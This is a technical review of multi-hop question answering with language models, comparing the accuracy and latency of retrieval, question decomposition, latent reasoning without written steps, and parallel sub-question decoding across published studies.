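Prolog had already found an answer before the final call for 73% of questions in HotpotQA and 80% in 2WikiMultiHopQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the final call replaced a correct Prolog answer with a wrong one in 3.8% of questions. However, it also answers some questions on which Prolog fails because it needs strings to match exactly. For example, one question asks what the Hawker Hurricane and No. 1455 Flight were both part of. Prolog found no match because the stored facts listed "Royal Air Force (RAF)" for one and "No. 11 Group RAF" for the other. When the researchers removed the passages and facts from the final prompt, leaving only Prolog's answer, exact match fell by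 8 points on HotpotQA but by only 1.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Skipping the call whenever Prolog has an answer might therefore save 10 seconds with little loss of accuracy, at least on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The model also accounts for most of the response time in a more elaborate system. *StepChain GraphRAG* (Ni, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits each question into sub-questions and builds a graph of people, places and relations from the retrieved passages as it goes. For each sub-question, it follows links from the most relevant entries in the graph and gives the resulting chains to the model. A question took about 80 seconds with GPT-4o, 90 with Qwen-2.5-72B and 94 with Llama-3.3-70B. Searching, following links and updating the graph took less than 3 seconds of each total.

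Faster graph software would therefore save at most about 4% of the wait. The model's workload is heavy in this design because it also has to read every newly retrieved passage and extract the entities and relations. The GPT-4o time includes network delays and rate limits. With GPT-4o, the full system averaged 57.7% exact match over the three datasets, compared with 50.1% without question decomposition. Ni and colleagues don't give a time for the version without decomposition, so we don't know how much of the 80 seconds decomposition adds.

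### The slowest questions

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, self-ask took 56.1 seconds or less on half of the questions, but 5,068 seconds, almost an hour and a half, on the slowest. The mean, 448 seconds, is far from both. Without the slowest question, the mean would still be about 354 seconds, so several questions must have taken a very long time.

π-CoT had a much shorter tail. Its slowest question never took more than 2.5 times its median, whereas self-ask's slowest on MuSiQue took 133 times its median. Wan and colleagues explain this by the structure of the methods. Once π-CoT has a plan, it has a finite list of steps to carry out, while self-ask and IRCoT continue until they meet a stopping condition.

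This explanation seems incomplete. The researchers limited both loops to four iterations, so a question that took 5,068 seconds must have averaged more than 1,000 seconds per iteration. The number of iterations can't explain that, but a model that keeps generating text until it reaches its output limit could, and a lower limit would be a simple remedy. The longest response times may therefore have more to do with the implementation than with asking follow-up questions in a loop.

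Fifty questions are also too few to show much about rare delays. If one question in a hundred caused a very long π-CoT run, a sample of 50 would include no such question about 60% of the time. The IRCoT figures exclude two questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and two from MuSiQue that ended in errors, which may make IRCoT look slightly better than it was.

A short tail doesn't make a method fast, either. The slowest HotpotQA question took single retrieval 44 seconds, less than π-CoT's median of 62.

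These tests used a search index on local hardware, which is faster to search than the live web. *SpecHop* (2026) measured an average of 0.44 seconds for a local search and 4.15 seconds for a web search, with some web searches taking much longer because of slow page downloads. A method that searches the web three or four times in a row risks a slow download each time.

### Two kinds of serving software

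The four methods did not all run on the same software, which is the biggest problem with the comparison. Single retrieval and π-CoT used vLLM, a program designed to run language models efficiently. Self-ask and IRCoT used FlashRAG, a research toolkit that loaded the model into its own process. The hardware and the model were the same, but differences in speed between the two pairs could come from the software.

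The token counts suggest that much of the difference in response time came from the toolkit used for the timings. In the 2023 timings by Xu and colleagues, output length accounted for most of the wait. In this comparison, IRCoT wrote the least, about 47 tokens per HotpotQA question, but was the slowest on average, while π-CoT wrote 483 tokens in little more than half the time. IRCoT's long prompts are a likely cause. Each prompt largely repeats the one before, and in the accuracy runs vLLM could reuse about 51,500 of the 62,000 tokens. If the toolkit instead processed each prompt from scratch, this prefill step could have taken most of IRCoT's time.

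*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) compares the older methods more fairly, because all of them used GPT-4o-mini through the same commercial service. The table averages results over the same three datasets, with small passage collections and a strong retriever.

| Method | Exact match (%) | Model calls | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 48.2 | 1 | not reported | not reported |
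| IRCoT | 44.2 | 2.92 | 74 | 6.4 |
| Self-ask | 35.7 | 6.36 | 98 | 8.0 |
| Least-to-most | 40.7 | 5.38 | 424 | 11.0 |
| Hi-Q | 57.9 | 5.70 | 558 | 13.5 |

IRCoT was faster than self-ask in this study, although its prompts were almost ten times as long. Wan and colleagues found that its median time was longer than self-ask's on every dataset. IRCoT took 6.4 seconds in one study and averaged between 113 and 198 seconds in the other. The studies also used different models, so their times aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that it's hard to treat either set of times as a property of the method.

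In *A2RAG*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also ran IRCoT on GPT-4o-mini, with a fixed limit on the number of steps. On 180 HotpotQA questions, it averaged 4.8 seconds per question, and 95% of questions finished within 7.5 seconds. On 150 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 5.6 and 8.8 seconds. The 95th percentile leaves out the slowest questions, so it can't be compared with a maximum, but these results don't suggest that extremely slow questions are inherent to IRCoT.

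The comparison between single retrieval and π-CoT is sounder, since both used vLLM. π-CoT took 4.4 to 6.6 times as long as single retrieval. The ratio can be lower for other multi-step methods. In *SEARCH-R* (2026), plain retrieval with GPT-4o-mini took 5.4 seconds per question and the multi-step method took 18.8, or 3.5 times as long. Another method, ChainRAG, took 12.9 seconds with a prebuilt graph of sentences, but over a minute when it built the graph for each question.

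Single retrieval was more accurate on average than the older methods, IRCoT, self-ask and least-to-most prompting, although IRCoT was ahead on HotpotQA, with 59.9% against 57.3%. Exact match may understate how well self-ask did in particular. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, self-ask trailed single retrieval by 22 points on exact match but by only 2 on F1, so many of its answers probably contained the right words along with others. Even on F1, neither self-ask nor least-to-most prompting scored higher on average than single retrieval.

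### When the model already has the passages

Searching for evidence takes up part of the response time in all these methods. To test whether decomposition also helps the model reason, Wan and colleagues compared π-CoT with a plain chain of thought on prompts that already contained the necessary passages, mixed with irrelevant ones. The table shows the exact-match scores for Llama-3.3-70B, in per cent.

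| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one call | 62.4 | 76.4 | 51.2 |
| π-CoT, 4.4 to 4.9 calls | 58.0 | 72.8 | 46.4 |

The plain chain scored 3.6 to 4.8 points higher. The two methods' F1 scores were within 1.4 points of each other on every dataset, which suggests that π-CoT's answers differed more in form than in content. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small reasoning model from 2025, scored about the same with either method.

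Wan and colleagues did not time this experiment, but the earlier timing assumptions give rough estimates. On HotpotQA, the plain chain of 110 tokens would take 2.5 seconds. π-CoT's 412 tokens and 4.37 calls would take 9.6 seconds, with no gain in accuracy.

The result was very different on PhantomWiki, a benchmark that generates articles about invented people, so a model can't have seen the facts in training. Answering its questions means following family ties, friendships and hobbies through many steps. A typical question requires finding the person whose hobby is aerospace, then that person's friend, and then counting the friend's friends. Several people may share a hobby, and each may have several friends, so the number of possibilities to track grows quickly.

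On the small version, PhantomWiki-S, π-CoT raised Llama's F1 from 71.9% to 91.4% and exact match from 52.8% to 78.8%. The small reasoning model's exact match rose by a similar amount, from 54.4% to 82.7%. The two methods were about equally accurate on easy questions, but π-CoT's advantage grew with the number of steps.

The gain seems to come from having software keep the list of candidates. Extra computation alone does not explain it. The researchers also ran Llama with self-consistency over eight chains of thought per question, which used about twice as many output tokens as π-CoT, yet exact match was 53.1%, slightly lower than with a single chain.

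This took about 24 model calls per question instead of one. Under the same assumptions, the wait grows from about 8 seconds to 39 if the calls run in sequence. Many of the calls check separate candidates and could run at the same time.

With ten times as many articles, the method needed 40 calls to Llama and 2.8 million prompt tokens per question, though the server could reuse nearly all of those tokens. F1 rose from 41.7% to 56.9%, but exact match rose only from 27.5% to 31.1%.

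### Splitting more than the question needs

A model may not adjust the number of sub-queries to suit the question. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-32B to write at most five sub-queries per question. It wrote exactly five for 93.3% of the questions in MultiHop-RAG, another multi-hop dataset, and for 98.6% of those in HotpotQA. Yet 73% of the MultiHop-RAG questions and 91% of the HotpotQA questions needed only two or three pieces of evidence. The number of sub-queries had practically no correlation with the number of pieces needed, so the model appears to have taken the maximum as the number to write.

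The software ran a search for the original question and for each sub-query, then merged the results. The table shows how often the top 4 or top 10 results for MultiHop-RAG questions included at least one relevant passage. The times cover retrieval but not writing the answer. A reranker is a smaller model that reads each passage with the question and sorts the passages by relevance.

| Retrieval method | Top 4 (%) | Top 10 (%) | Seconds per question |
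|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 61.1 | 78.1 | 0.03 |
| Decomposition | 65.5 | 81.0 | 16.7 |
| Reranker | 68.7 | 78.1 | 0.88 |
| Decomposition and reranker | 76.3 | 87.2 | 18.9 |

Adding the reranker to a single search improved the top 4 results more than decomposition did, and took about a twentieth of the time. Using both improved them further. Decomposition finds passages that the first search misses, and the reranker then removes much of the noise that comes with them. The gains in HotpotQA answers were small, with exact match rising from 25.4% with one search to 26.1% with decomposition, 26.4% with the reranker and 28.1% with both.

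Nearly all of the 16.7 seconds is spent running the model. That looks high for the amount of text, since five sub-queries of 15 tokens each would take about 1.8 seconds at the speeds assumed earlier. Ammann and colleagues note that a system can store the sub-queries and skip this step when a question is repeated. This would help a service that gets many identical questions, but new questions would still need the step.

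Splitting a question unnecessarily can also make the answer worse, because a sub-question may drop a condition that the original contained. Hi-Q, the most accurate method in the earlier table, therefore tries to answer the whole question first. It splits the question in two only if the model can't find an answer in the retrieved passages, and it treats each half the same way. When Kim and colleagues compared this with splitting every time on 300 questions, always splitting lowered exact match from 60.7% to 57.3%. A 3.4-point difference on a sample of this size could be partly chance, but exact match fell on all three datasets.

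Many questions that look multi-hop don't need splitting. Every question in MuSiQue has at least two hops, yet Hi-Q found the retrieved passages insufficient for only 503 of 1,000. Its answers to the other 497 were not all correct. Liu and colleagues' system starts with a lightweight lookup and continues only if the evidence is insufficient. In their experiments, it stopped at the first stage for 58% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions.

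It can be hard to tell from a question alone how many searches it needs. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on MuSiQue questions to choose between no retrieval, one search and several searches. It chose several for 959 of 1,000 questions and did slightly worse than always choosing several.

*Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the first extra search improved accuracy on multi-hop questions the most. Later searches added little or lowered accuracy, though each took about as long as the one before.

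More searching can't help a model when the retrieved text already contains the answer. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) found that the retrieved text contained the right answer for 77% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset, but Llama-3.3-70B answered only 35% to 78% correctly. For such cases, they tried decomposition within a single call, prompting the model to write the question as a short database query, much like π-CoT's plan, and then trace each part of it through the text before answering.

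The prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2% on HotpotQA, from 48.8% to 61.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 35.2% to 43.8% on MuSiQue. Sub-questions in plain English gave smaller gains on all three. In the baseline, the model answered directly, so some of the improvement may come from writing any reasoning at all. The prompt typically adds 100 to 200 output tokens, which take 2 to 4 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token, and requires no further calls.

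## How much current models gain from written steps

How much a model gains from written reasoning of any kind, including a database query, depends on what it can do without writing and on whether it would have written its reasoning anyway. A study can therefore find that asking for steps brings little gain, either because the model did not need them or because it already wrote them without being asked. In the second case, the steps themselves may still help.

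### Two and three lookups with nothing written

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. Suppose a model has to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and may write only the answer. It has to find the 86 and use it for a second lookup before it produces its first token. The table shows how often two models from 2025 answered questions of this kind correctly, in per cent:

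| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, although it is newer.

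These questions are hard to answer correctly by luck or memory. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The facts in a question have little to do with each other, so few documents will contain the combined answer. The questions also avoid phrases like "the 17th US president", which is practically a name for Andrew Johnson and would turn two hops into one.

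The Gemini scores are less certain than the others. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. If the interface sometimes hid the reasoning, the scores are too high. Scores also depend on which facts are chosen. On a subset of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

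Counting helps with two lookups, which should fit into one pass, because the filler gives the model more positions to work in. He and colleagues found that filler could not replace written steps, but their task needed many steps in a row, and filler doesn't record intermediate results. Filler also adds very little time because it is part of the prompt. At the prefill speed assumed earlier, a few hundred more prompt tokens take well under a tenth of a second, whereas writing 300 tokens takes 6 seconds.

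Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The harder question adds one lookup, which depends on the sum. Yet when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 chained two or three lookups without a mistake. It can evidently chain lookups in one pass, and the hard part seems to be recalling a fact from its weights halfway through.

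GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, is much better at this than its predecessors. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly, with one more hop each time. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, over 20 to 50 attempts per version:

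| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers. The test used only one question in four lengths, so it can't give an average for Astra, but it suggests that there is still a limit and that it has moved by a hop or two.

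In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff built on research by Ryan Greenblatt and tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, it was about 3 minutes. They also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, needed for a correct answer. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. Writing that many tokens at 20 milliseconds each would take 30 seconds, so a strong model can save a lot of time by answering immediately when it can do so correctly.

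The horizon without written reasoning has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. With written reasoning, an earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days. At these rates, the horizon would grow about 4-fold over two years without written reasoning and about 16-fold with it. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

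The trend pointed to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. Rough estimates for Astra already range from 8 minutes to an hour, but they depend on adding ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks and assuming Astra scores zero on them. Astra did so well on the existing tests that, without the imaginary ones, its results put no useful upper limit on its horizon.

### When the model knows both facts

Tests on real facts leave some doubt about what a model has memorised. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) removed that doubt by training models on invented facts. In their fictional saga, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts,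 and the models were tested on whether they could combine them.

All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Taken alone, this would suggest that models can't combine separately learned facts at all.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had to supply the real fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it could have answered at most roughly 65% of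 the questions by combining them. That puts its compositionality gap at roughly 70%, which is large, but the model can't have memorised the answers it got right.

The model also got some direct answers right when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In the first case, it may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing. In the second, it doesn't need to recall anything from its weights, as with Opus 4.5 and the tables.

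A model can fail to combine facts even when it learned them in its original training rather than later, through fine-tuning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports this failure in a model trained from scratch on invented biographies, which answered 97% of one-hop questions and almost no two-hop questions. When the training text also presented combined facts about some of the people, the model could answer new two-hop questions about those people. This ability did not carry over to the other people in any of the nine formats tested.

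In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that, with enough training data, small models trained from scratch could learn to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions in a single pass. The amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly.

This may help explain why success on real facts is uneven. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that excludes questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Ordinary text probably combines facts about countries far more often than facts about particular years. The Tesla questions mostly have numbers as bridge entities,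 so the newer models' scores on them look like progress on a hard type of question.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. One task was to give the birth year of a book's author, and another was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of a given word.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model (%) | Gap in the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
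| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

Increasing model size helped mostly among the smaller models, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Reasoning reduced the gap, but the 18% that remained for o4-mini is surprising, since the model had up to 2,000 tokens to look up two facts. The prompt may partly explain this. It showed ten pairs of inputs and outputs without stating the task, so a model could fail by inferring the wrong task. OpenAI's two models may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

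A gap can look too large if the model happened to answer each sub-question correctly once but can't do so reliably. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a question only if the model gave consistent, correct answers to several wordings of every sub-question. Their 390 questions concern dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. The stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the cases an ordinary test would have counted and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

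How often models still failed depended heavily on how developers had trained them. On questions with two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%, although all three knew the individual facts about equally well. These rates come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. With six facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the failures to between a third and a fifth.

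In a separate test, Yu and colleagues put all the necessary facts about invented families, places and numbers in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases, but still got the main question wrong in 32 of them. Perhaps only stronger models can chain facts from a prompt in one pass, as Opus 4.5 did with the tables.

### Why the second lookup fails

The leading explanation is still that a model's upper layers never learn to look up facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their small transformers. For one-hop questions, a linear formula predicted the final layer's state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5 of 8, so the upper layers did little more than convert a finished answer into output. For two-hop questions, the formula was much less accurate.

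They then trained the upper layers to look up facts from internal states instead of from words, without using any two-hop questions in the training. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong. Running the model twice through the same layers worked even better, because the layers that could look up a fact in the first pass were available again in the second. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reuses layers in a similar way. That would fit its improvement on multi-hop questions, but the public tests can't separate the effect of reusing layers from that of a better model overall.

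Balesni and colleagues suggest much the same cause, and they also ruled out the simpler explanation that some second-hop facts are just stored in layers that come too early. If that were the only problem, about half of all pairs should be in the right order by chance and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was near zero. The model still couldn't combine the facts when they forced the order by training first-hop facts into layers 0 to 12 and second-hop facts into layers 12 to 24. Training it to form the bridge entity internally didn't work either, because what it learned did not carry over to new bridge entities.

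However, models that answer correctly don't always seem to work through the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that the final answer appears early in GPT-J, and the same happens in Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, a probe could read the final answer at the end of the question from around layer 4. It could read the first bridge entity only from around layer 5 or 6, even at the position where the question names its subject. The effect was absent on two-hop questions and grew stronger with more hops. The proposed explanation is that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and later layers pick among them. The evidence covers only two older models, and a model may not use an entity that a probe can read.

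Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that models can reach a correct answer in more than one way. In the film questions, the director left no readable trace, but when Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the intermediate word nearly always left a clear one. Across the tasks, the trace was either strong or nearly absent in 82% of examples, and its strength had little to do with accuracy.

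### What a request for steps adds

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School measured what users gain by asking for reasoning. They gave eight models the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for the answer without explanation or thinking, and another told the model to think step by step.

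Of the five models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from the second prompt, 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4 points, which could have been chance. The answers took 35% to 600% longer, an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

Over 25 attempts at each question, written reasoning lowered the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly every time by 17.2 points, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share by 10.1. This measure is very sensitive to rare mistakes. A model that gets a question right 99% of the time has a 78% chance of being right 25 times in a row, but at 97% the chance is only 47%. Written reasoning can therefore help on hard questions and still make a model less dependable on easy ones, a drawback that averages hide.

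Among the three reasoning models, asking for written steps raised accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly on every attempt also fell by 13.1 points.

These small changes are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps, because the reasoning models had already reasoned before giving their "direct" answers. If an extra 10 seconds is at most an 80% increase, the direct answers took at least 12 seconds, far longer than a model needs to write the letter of a multiple-choice option without reasoning first. The experiment therefore compares built-in reasoning with the same reasoning plus a request for more.

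When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction to answer directly and the required answer format, most models, including some older ones, wrote a short chain of thought without being asked. Part of the gain from "think step by step" therefore comes from comparing it with a prompt that told the model not to reason. A user who normally sends a question with no instruction should expect to gain less.

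### Requested and forced answers

Models often show their working even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* reviews 20 published comparisons of direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, and in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. The researchers then measured how much this matters, using 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off.

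The experiments compared two kinds of direct answer. For the requested baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working, but nothing enforces this. For the forced baseline, the software writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens. On one problem about dividing by a fraction, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens when asked for the answer alone, 12 when forced and 218 with a chain of thought. At 20 milliseconds per token, the requested answer took about 1.7 seconds to write, compared with 0.2 seconds for the forced one.

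Averaged over the 29 models, 43% of requested answers to mathematics questions ran past 16 tokens. About a third did even when the prompt forbade showing working under any circumstances. About two thirds of the long answers contained a reasoning step, and most of the others restated the question or added similar text. Models wrote long answers more often when a question was hard. On competition mathematics (MATH-500), the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with a chain of thought.

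If long requested answers do as well as a chain of thought, and short ones as well as forced answers, the two measured gains are related by

$$G_{\text{requested}} \approx (1 - w)\, G_{\text{forced}}$$

where *G* is the gain from a chain of thought over each baseline and *w* is the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens. On 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points over its forced answers. Since *w* was 79%, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over its requested answers, and the measured gain was 2.7. A study that used only requested answers could easily have concluded that Qwen4-Max no longer needs to reason in writing.

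The researchers also ran Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, one of which, BIG-Bench Hard, consists of tasks in logic and language. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Benchmark | Requested answer | Forced answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 |

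Qwen4-Max could answer most school mathematics problems without written steps, so it had little to gain from them on GSM8K, even over forced answers. The smaller models could answer far fewer without steps, and their median gain over forced answers was 59 points on GSM8K and 44 on MATH-500.

On HotpotQA, however, written steps gave the 29 models a median gain of only 0.7 points over forced answers and 1.6 over requested ones. This is the best evidence here that written steps add little, and it comes from multi-hop questions. But the prompt supplied ten passages containing the needed facts, so the models did not have to recall them, and many HotpotQA questions don't require combining facts. Wan and colleagues likewise found that splitting a question into more steps brought no gain on HotpotQA once the model had the passages. Neither result applies to questions that a model has to answer from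 memory.

The forced baseline on HotpotQA was also less strict. Models could write up to 64 tokens because some answers are long names, and about 6% of requested answers within that length contained some reasoning. Gains also varied considerably around the median. The mean gain over forced answers was −1.3 points, while the six additional models gained between 1.3 and 8.4 points.

Forcing an answer has side effects. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out any working when asked for the answer alone, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the software wrote the start of its reply. A forced answer measures what a model can do without written steps only if the unusual format doesn't change its behaviour in other ways.

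### Useless steps or redundant requests

The Wharton results for reasoning models and Qwen4-Max's 2.7-point gain both support the claim that asking for steps is redundant, because the models were already reasoning without being asked. Neither result supports the claim that the steps themselves are useless. Two other results count against that claim: Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points over forced answers, and the models Yu and colleagues tested failed less often when allowed to write.

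The tests of two- and three-hop questions prevent written reasoning, so they help show when written steps are useful. Models can answer a growing range of questions without the steps, but still only up to a few hops. A strong model in 2026 probably needs no written steps for the question about the director of *Jaws*, because the facts are famous and the chain is short. It may still need them for a chain of obscure facts.

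Whether asking for written steps is redundant also depends on how the model is set up. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* compared requested steps with built-in reasoning in eight open-weight models, seven of them from the Qwen family. On MATH-500, the models averaged 90.2% with a prompted chain of thought and reasoning mode off, and 85.5% with reasoning mode on. About one in eight attempts with built-in reasoning hit the 30,720-token limit and counted as wrong. Models that rarely hit the limit did better with built-in reasoning than with the prompt.

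When limited to 3,072 tokens, the same limit as the prompted chains, built-in reasoning scored only 51.7%. Writing that many tokens takes about a minute at the speeds assumed earlier. Within that time, these models did better with the reasoning mode switched off and a prompt asking for steps. But the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

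Asking a model for a quick answer doesn't reliably produce one. Examples seem to work better than instructions. When the prompt contained five example problems with only their answers, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Average accuracy also fell by 5.7 points, presumably because the models had stopped reasoning. Counting the tokens in a model's replies is a way to check how often it reasons without being asked. On mathematics, a sample of 50 questions gave almost the same ranking of models as the full set.

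## Solving sub-questions in parallel and writing fewer tokens

When a model needs written steps, most of the wait comes from writing tokens one after another. Several copies of the model can shorten the wait by writing at the same time, or one model can do its reasoning in fewer passes.

In the *Jaws* and *Alien* example, parallel calls were slightly slower than a single chain of thought because each sub-question took only 35 tokens. Reasoning models often write much more. Suppose each of the five sub-questions takes 350 tokens instead, with the same 0.3 seconds of overhead per call and 20 milliseconds per token. The call that splits up the question still takes 1.0 second.

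| Way of answering | Calculation (seconds) | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| One written chain | 0.3 + 5 × 350 × 0.02 | 35.3 s |
| Decomposition, calls in sequence | 1.0 + 5 × (0.3 + 350 × 0.02) | 37.5 s |
| Decomposition, independent calls in parallel | 1.0 + 3 × (0.3 + 350 × 0.02) | 22.9 s |

The parallel version becomes faster than the single chain once each sub-question takes more than 40 tokens. But it can never be more than 1.67 times as fast (5 ÷ 3), because the five sub-questions form three levels that have to run one after another.

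Solving sub-questions in parallel saves more time when a question has more independent parts. To find the oldest of the directors of ten films, a model has to answer 21 sub-questions, but they still form only three levels. One chain would take 147 seconds and the parallel version about 23, plus a little for the longer plan. Decomposition saves no time when each hop depends on the one before. Finding the birth date of the director of *Jaws* would take 14.3 seconds in one chain and 15.6 with decomposition, because the second hop has to wait for the first and the splitting call adds about a second.

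### Slow branches and wasted work

These figures assume that every sub-question takes equally long. In practice, call times vary, and a level lasts as long as its slowest call. If one call in 20 takes three times as long as usual, the chance that a level includes a slow call is 10% with 2 calls and 64% with 20.

Software can avoid some of this waiting by starting each call as soon as its own inputs are ready. Suppose the model needs 700 tokens to identify the director of *Jaws* and 350 to find the director's birth date, but 350 and 700 for *Alien*. The answer takes 36.9 seconds if both birth-date calls wait until both directors are known, and 29.9 seconds if each call starts once its own film's director is known.

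Parallel calls also use more computation. Each call processes its own prompt, and because the calls don't have access to one another's results, two may look up the same thing. Duplicated work can also make a system look faster than it is, because researchers often define speed-up as the time all the work would take in sequence, divided by the time along the critical path. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains groups of research agents, warns that redundant agents can inflate this ratio. In the example above, the ratio is 37.5 ÷ 22.9, or 1.6. Adding three useless calls to the first level would raise it to 2.6, but the user would still wait 22.9 seconds.

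### Outlines and dependency graphs

Early systems used prompts to organise the parallel work. In *Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023), the model first writes a short outline of its answer, then expands all the points at once. In one example, this cut the response time from 22 seconds to 12 with Claude, and from 43 to 16 with Vicuna-33B, an open model.

The method suits long answers whose structure the model can plan ahead, such as a list of tips, but not step-by-step reasoning. The survey *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) notes that it ignores dependencies between the points. If one point were the director of *Jaws* and another the director's birth date, the second branch would start without the name and have to find it separately, perhaps with a different result.

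Mao, Prakash and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Skeleton Graph Decoding* that methods of this kind often lower the quality of answers. Their method asks the model which sub-problems depend on which, passes each result to the sub-problems that need it, and runs only the independent ones in parallel. It was 1.69 times as fast as the methods they compared it with and improved quality by up to 51%. LLMCompiler, another early system, applied the same principle to tool calls. A planner writes a graph of the calls, and software starts each one when its inputs are ready.

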